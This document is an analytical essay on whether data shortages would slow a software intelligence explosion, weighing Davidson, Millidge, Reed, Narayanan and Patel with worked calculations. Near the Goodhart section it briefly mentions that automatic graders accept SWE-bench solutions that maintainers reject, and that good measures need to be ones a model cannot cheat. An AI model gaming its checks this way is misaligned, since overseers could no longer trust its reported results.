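Davidson divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, a classification he credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as more pages like Wikipedia's. A developer short of quality needs data that shows the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to difficult maths problems. A developer short of coverage needs data on skills that its existing data does not show at all. For example, a thousand finished financial models do not show how a banker builds one in Excel.

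Davidson thinks the quantity of data will hardly matter during an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which by definition means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. Running more experiments doesn't require more data either, because researchers can test each new method on the same text.

Davidson worries more about data quality. Developers have so far improved their data mostly by extracting what people already know. They filter out poor web pages, pay bankers to demonstrate their work, or have a model rebuild a program that human engineers wrote. Davidson calls the best data they can easily get this way the human-quality ceiling. Once developers reach it, they have nothing left to extract, so an AI system would have to make better examples than any it had seen. It could do this by thinking about a problem for a very long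 time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly.

Davidson expects that training AI to surpass experts will be harder than training it to copy them, but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already write tasks they could not do themselves, and AI systems have passed human level on tasks that a computer can check.

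AI's own inventions would cause the shortage of coverage. Current models have learned a lot about the Transformer from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If AI researchers replaced the Transformer with something better, hardly any text about the replacement would exist. A person could learn the new design from a few papers, but a model that learns inefficiently could not. AI might therefore fall behind people in working with the techniques it invented, even if it matched them on older ones.

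AI systems could write the missing tutorials and practise with the new technique, but this would take time and compute, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. The tax would disappear once AI learned new ideas about as efficiently as people do.

### A constant handicap or a growing one

Davidson's central claim is that a data shortage would lengthen every generation of AI by about the same proportion. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter gives an example. Without a shortage, AI might take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a shortage, these steps might take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much shorter than the first.

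The arithmetic is right, but everything depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose each generation would take q times as long as the last without any shortage, and the shortage multiplies these times by a factor that itself grows by h each generation. Progress then accelerates only if

q × h < 1

The table starts from generations of 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so q is 0.75.

| Handicap | Months for each generation | First four generations | Next four |
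|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 … | 33 months | 10 months |
| Each takes 50% longer | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 … | 49 months | 16 months |
| 50% longer at first, with the factor growing by half each time | 18, 20.3, 22.8, 25.6 … | 87 months | 139 months |
| Each takes six extra months | 18, 15, 12.8, 11.1 … | 57 months | 34 months |

In the second row, progress accelerates as it would have anyway. In the third, q × h is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so progress slows, with each generation taking an eighth longer than the last. The last row has a six-month floor, and acceleration gradually fades into steady growth. Davidson's argument applies to shortages that AI systems can overcome with more work, since faster systems also do that work faster, but not to waiting for something that takes a fixed number of months.

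With q at 0.75, the factor could grow by up to a third each generation before acceleration stopped. The limit may be lower. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research. If efficiency doubles once per generation, each generation needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the last. AI researchers who are twice as productive would finish it in 0.89 times as long. That would make q 0.89, and the factor would cancel the acceleration if it grew by just over 12 per cent a generation.

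Even a constant handicap could look like the end of acceleration when it first appeared. If generations took 12 and 9 months and AI then reached the human-quality ceiling, the next three would take 10.1, 7.6 and 5.7 months. The third generation would take longer than the second, but the fourth and fifth would each be shorter than the one before.

Davidson also considers a version in which data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would already reflect this slowdown. The slowdown would end at the ceiling, so progress would then accelerate more than the old trend suggested. He leans towards an abrupt change instead, because constructing new data is a different job from extracting data.

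### How much software progress comes from data

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most software progress comes from data. If he is right, Davidson's claim that an explosion does not need more data would be misleading.

Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Llama 2, an older model from Meta. Their designs and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much better matched to the skills people test. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling material that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

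Millidge was arguing from experience, and he proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. It combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

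This supports Millidge, but the largest runs used only 10^19 operations, about a millionth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training. Small models probably benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. Many design changes also help make very large runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

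The result is weaker evidence against Davidson's premise about quantity than it might seem. A run of 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens by the 20-token rule, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion, so the newer collections probably helped because their text was better rather than more plentiful. Davidson accepts that better data may explain a large part of past progress. He writes that if data becomes much harder to improve, forecasts of an explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive.

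The podcast's figures give a rough idea of the possible delay. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for

ln 12 / (ln 12 + ln 3.7) ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of the progress. If progress in data ran at half its old speed and progress in design continued as before, software would improve at two thirds of the old rate, and each generation would take 1.5 times as long. Progress in data would have to fall below a quarter of its old speed to exceed Davidson's factor of two.

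But a temporary head start from human data is different from a permanent source of progress. Davidson takes a similar problem with compute much more seriously. Some algorithms work better in larger training runs. If progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute, he says, the return to research would also be half as large, which could block an explosion. The same reasoning could apply to data. If two thirds of past progress came from human expertise that AI can no longer draw on, the remaining third would imply a return of about 0.4 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow.

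Davidson can avoid this conclusion only if AI keeps finding ways to improve data. Each improvement may take more research than the one before, but every doubling of research has to bring as many improvements as the last. There is some support for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has pointed out, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements in pretraining text by trial and error. They would train small models on differently filtered text and keep whatever worked. But most of those improvements came from selecting better pages from the same archive, Common Crawl, and that can't continue forever.

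The evidence for a constant handicap is strongest where a computer can check the results. Developers have been getting closer to expert-quality data for some time, yet Epoch AI found that progress in mathematics and programming had sped up. AI systems also went well beyond human examples in mathematics without an obvious slowdown. Computers can check the results of some AI research too. There is no similar evidence for work that only an expert can judge, because AI has not yet gone far enough past the experts. The systems that make the data would improve with each generation, but so would the standard their data had to meet. Current evidence cannot rule out a handicap that grows by 12 per cent.

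### Learning methods that transfer

Better sample efficiency would ease nearly all of these shortages, and current models are far less sample-efficient than people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times as many. Evolution may have given people a head start, but Patel points out that the human genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model's parameters.

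Making models larger would not close the gap. In the equation for prediction error, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, the model's size and the amount of text contribute separate terms. When a model is compute-optimal, the size term is b/a times the text term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same error with less text, by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, this is about 8.5. Matching people would require a different way of learning.

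Davidson suggests several ways AI researchers could get around a shortage of data. They could improve training algorithms, try entirely new designs, or turn a little real data into a lot of practice material. They could also build on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its input without any change to its parameters. He thinks some combination would probably work, although he is unsure how much more sample-efficient language model training has become so far.

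He then argues that a method discovered on digital tasks would also work elsewhere. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either. The Transformer began as a way to process text and is now also used for images, sound and robotics. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone studied algebra, yet people can learn it. Developers could test for transfer by designing a method with maths and programming tasks and measuring how quickly a system using it learns an unfamiliar video game or a specialised accounting program.

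Most of these examples show only that a learning method can be general, but Davidson's argument needs one that is also sample-efficient. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, and its chess network didn't help it learn Go. The Transformer spread to images and sound because large collections of both already existed. Human learning is the only clear example of a method that is both general and sample-efficient. It shows that such a method is possible, but gives little idea of how long AI researchers would take to find one.

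The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the outside world to limit the speed of AI development. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against his view. Millidge already sees some transfer from reinforcement learning. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls a lasting gap between simulation and reality possible but unlikely.

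### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Reed (2026) objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a perfect learner needs relevant data, so making a model a thousand times more sample-efficient would not help if there were none. He argues that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anybody doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. For other jobs, he compares current training to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games.

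Chip factories are Davidson's most concrete example. In the thought experiment he gave Transformer, every TSMC employee would be recorded at work and would answer questions whenever the AI had a problem. Developers would still have to learn how to use this new kind of data, one of the small frictions that Reed expects to add up to several years.

Davidson imagines almost the same project and is much more hopeful. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months of recording would give AI 300 years of experience in every job. But this plan depends on solving sample efficiency first. If a person needs five years to learn a job, the recordings would hold 60 times as much experience, plenty for a model that learned a little less efficiently than a person. A model that needed a thousand times as much experience as a person would need 5,000 years of recordings.

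How often developers must repeat the exercise may matter more than how long it takes. The recordings would cause a single delay if an AI system could learn to run one factory and apply most of that knowledge to the next. But if every new generation of chips brought problems that only the staff on site understood, the delay would recur, and chip production would have a floor like the one in the last row of the table.

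Reed also doubts that simulations could replace the missing records. He argues that an isolated AI system could not tell whether it was getting better at a job it had never seen anyone do well. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Some information also does not exist until people act. A company learns what customers will pay for a new product by trying to sell it, and no simulator could look up the answer beforehand, however intelligent it was.

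This is a strong argument against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that excels at everything, but a weaker one against a software intelligence explosion. An AI company does AI research every day, so it can record the work, study where its models fail and test improvements in real research. Reed counts running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects among the skills that AI would have to learn from experience, but AI developers already employ people with those skills. Chip factories are not part of the software loop.

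A system with gaps in its abilities could still be very powerful. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, argues in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that people might have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

### What self-driving cars show

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how slowly AI can improve outside a simulator. According to Prospect, they attribute the delay to the many unusual situations that arise on the road. They have also studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and these systems often failed in real use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control.

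Narayanan told Cotra that AI could learn to handle unusual cases without engineers writing a rule for each one, but that much of this learning has to happen on real tasks in real organisations. A summary in his slides reads, "Learning from the internet is over." Mistakes in real organisations can be expensive, so people limit how freely AI can experiment there.

Some of the delay with cars came from inefficient learning, though. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting everything the teenager has seen in 16 years. It is evidently possible to learn from the physical world much faster than today's methods do.

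Efficient learning still cannot make rare events happen sooner. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100 million miles, a company's cars must drive about 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Ten thousand cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year could drive that far in about seven months. But the public would have to accept ten thousand unproven cars on the roads, and getting that acceptance may take longer than the seven months of driving.

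### Access to companies' private data

Many records of real work exist, but companies keep them private. A company's data may give it an advantage, and competitors could end up using an AI system trained on that data. According to Davidson, the winning sales pitch for business AI today is a promise never to train on the customer's data.

Davidson expects this to change as AI becomes more capable. An AI developer could pay a company more for its data than the company could earn from it, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Or the developer could train a separate model that only that company may use. The company would then keep its advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if developers could pool everyone's data.

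Companies might still hold out for more money. Davidson illustrates this with an imaginary sandwich industry in which three firms supply bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two did, it would earn $5, but the third firm could claim $4 because only it would know its part of the business. A firm offered an equal $3 share would earn more by refusing, so the deal that would make everyone richer may never happen. Davidson is not sure how realistic this is.

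Developers may be able to recreate some of the data instead. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks much private data is just the product of past labour, such as calling customers or conducting surveys. If AI can do that work, a rival can build its own version of the data. Customers' financial records are different, because a company has them only as long as customers trust it.

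Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise, and singles out Europe, with its long history in science and industry. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. His reasoning depends on competition, because a firm that refuses to share its data may lose customers to one that agrees. A public hospital or a tax office faces much less pressure, so his guess is a poor guide to when AI would learn their work.

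### Getting to automated research

Davidson concedes that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If practice on one kind of task continues to give models little help with others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of a large and varied job. His factor of two excludes this delay because it would come before the explosion.

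A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI may need to learn about as efficiently as people before progress can accelerate without more compute, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field. Sample efficiency would then have to improve before the explosion, not as a result of it. Davidson partly answers this in his footnotes, where he says AI could make up for inefficient learning with speed, numbers and constant checking, while people continued to do the parts of research that have little data.

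Patel changed his mind about this same phase. Earlier in 2026 he argued that developers needed at least hundreds of experts for each skill they wanted a model to have, and he left open whether models that learn so inefficiently could do the research needed to fix the problem. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) answers that they probably can. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Previously he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

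Progress in mathematics persuaded him. AI systems solved famous problems by being persistent and combining ideas from different fields, but showed little sign that they could invent new theories. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where developers mainly want to know whether a method works. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

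Patel has not dismissed data as unimportant. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat. Good measures already exist, he argues, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that machine-learning researchers with no other expertise made the main improvements in pretraining data, so automated AI researchers could make them too. That inference is reasonable given his podcast's experiment, but the experiment did not cover the later stages of training, where he had found in an earlier essay that experts were needed most.

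Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software can improve so far on fixed resources. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI sets off a lasting feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance of such a loop above 50 per cent and expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated.

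Erdil still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The amount of practice the AI needs for each new game would be better evidence about Davidson's argument than whether it wins.
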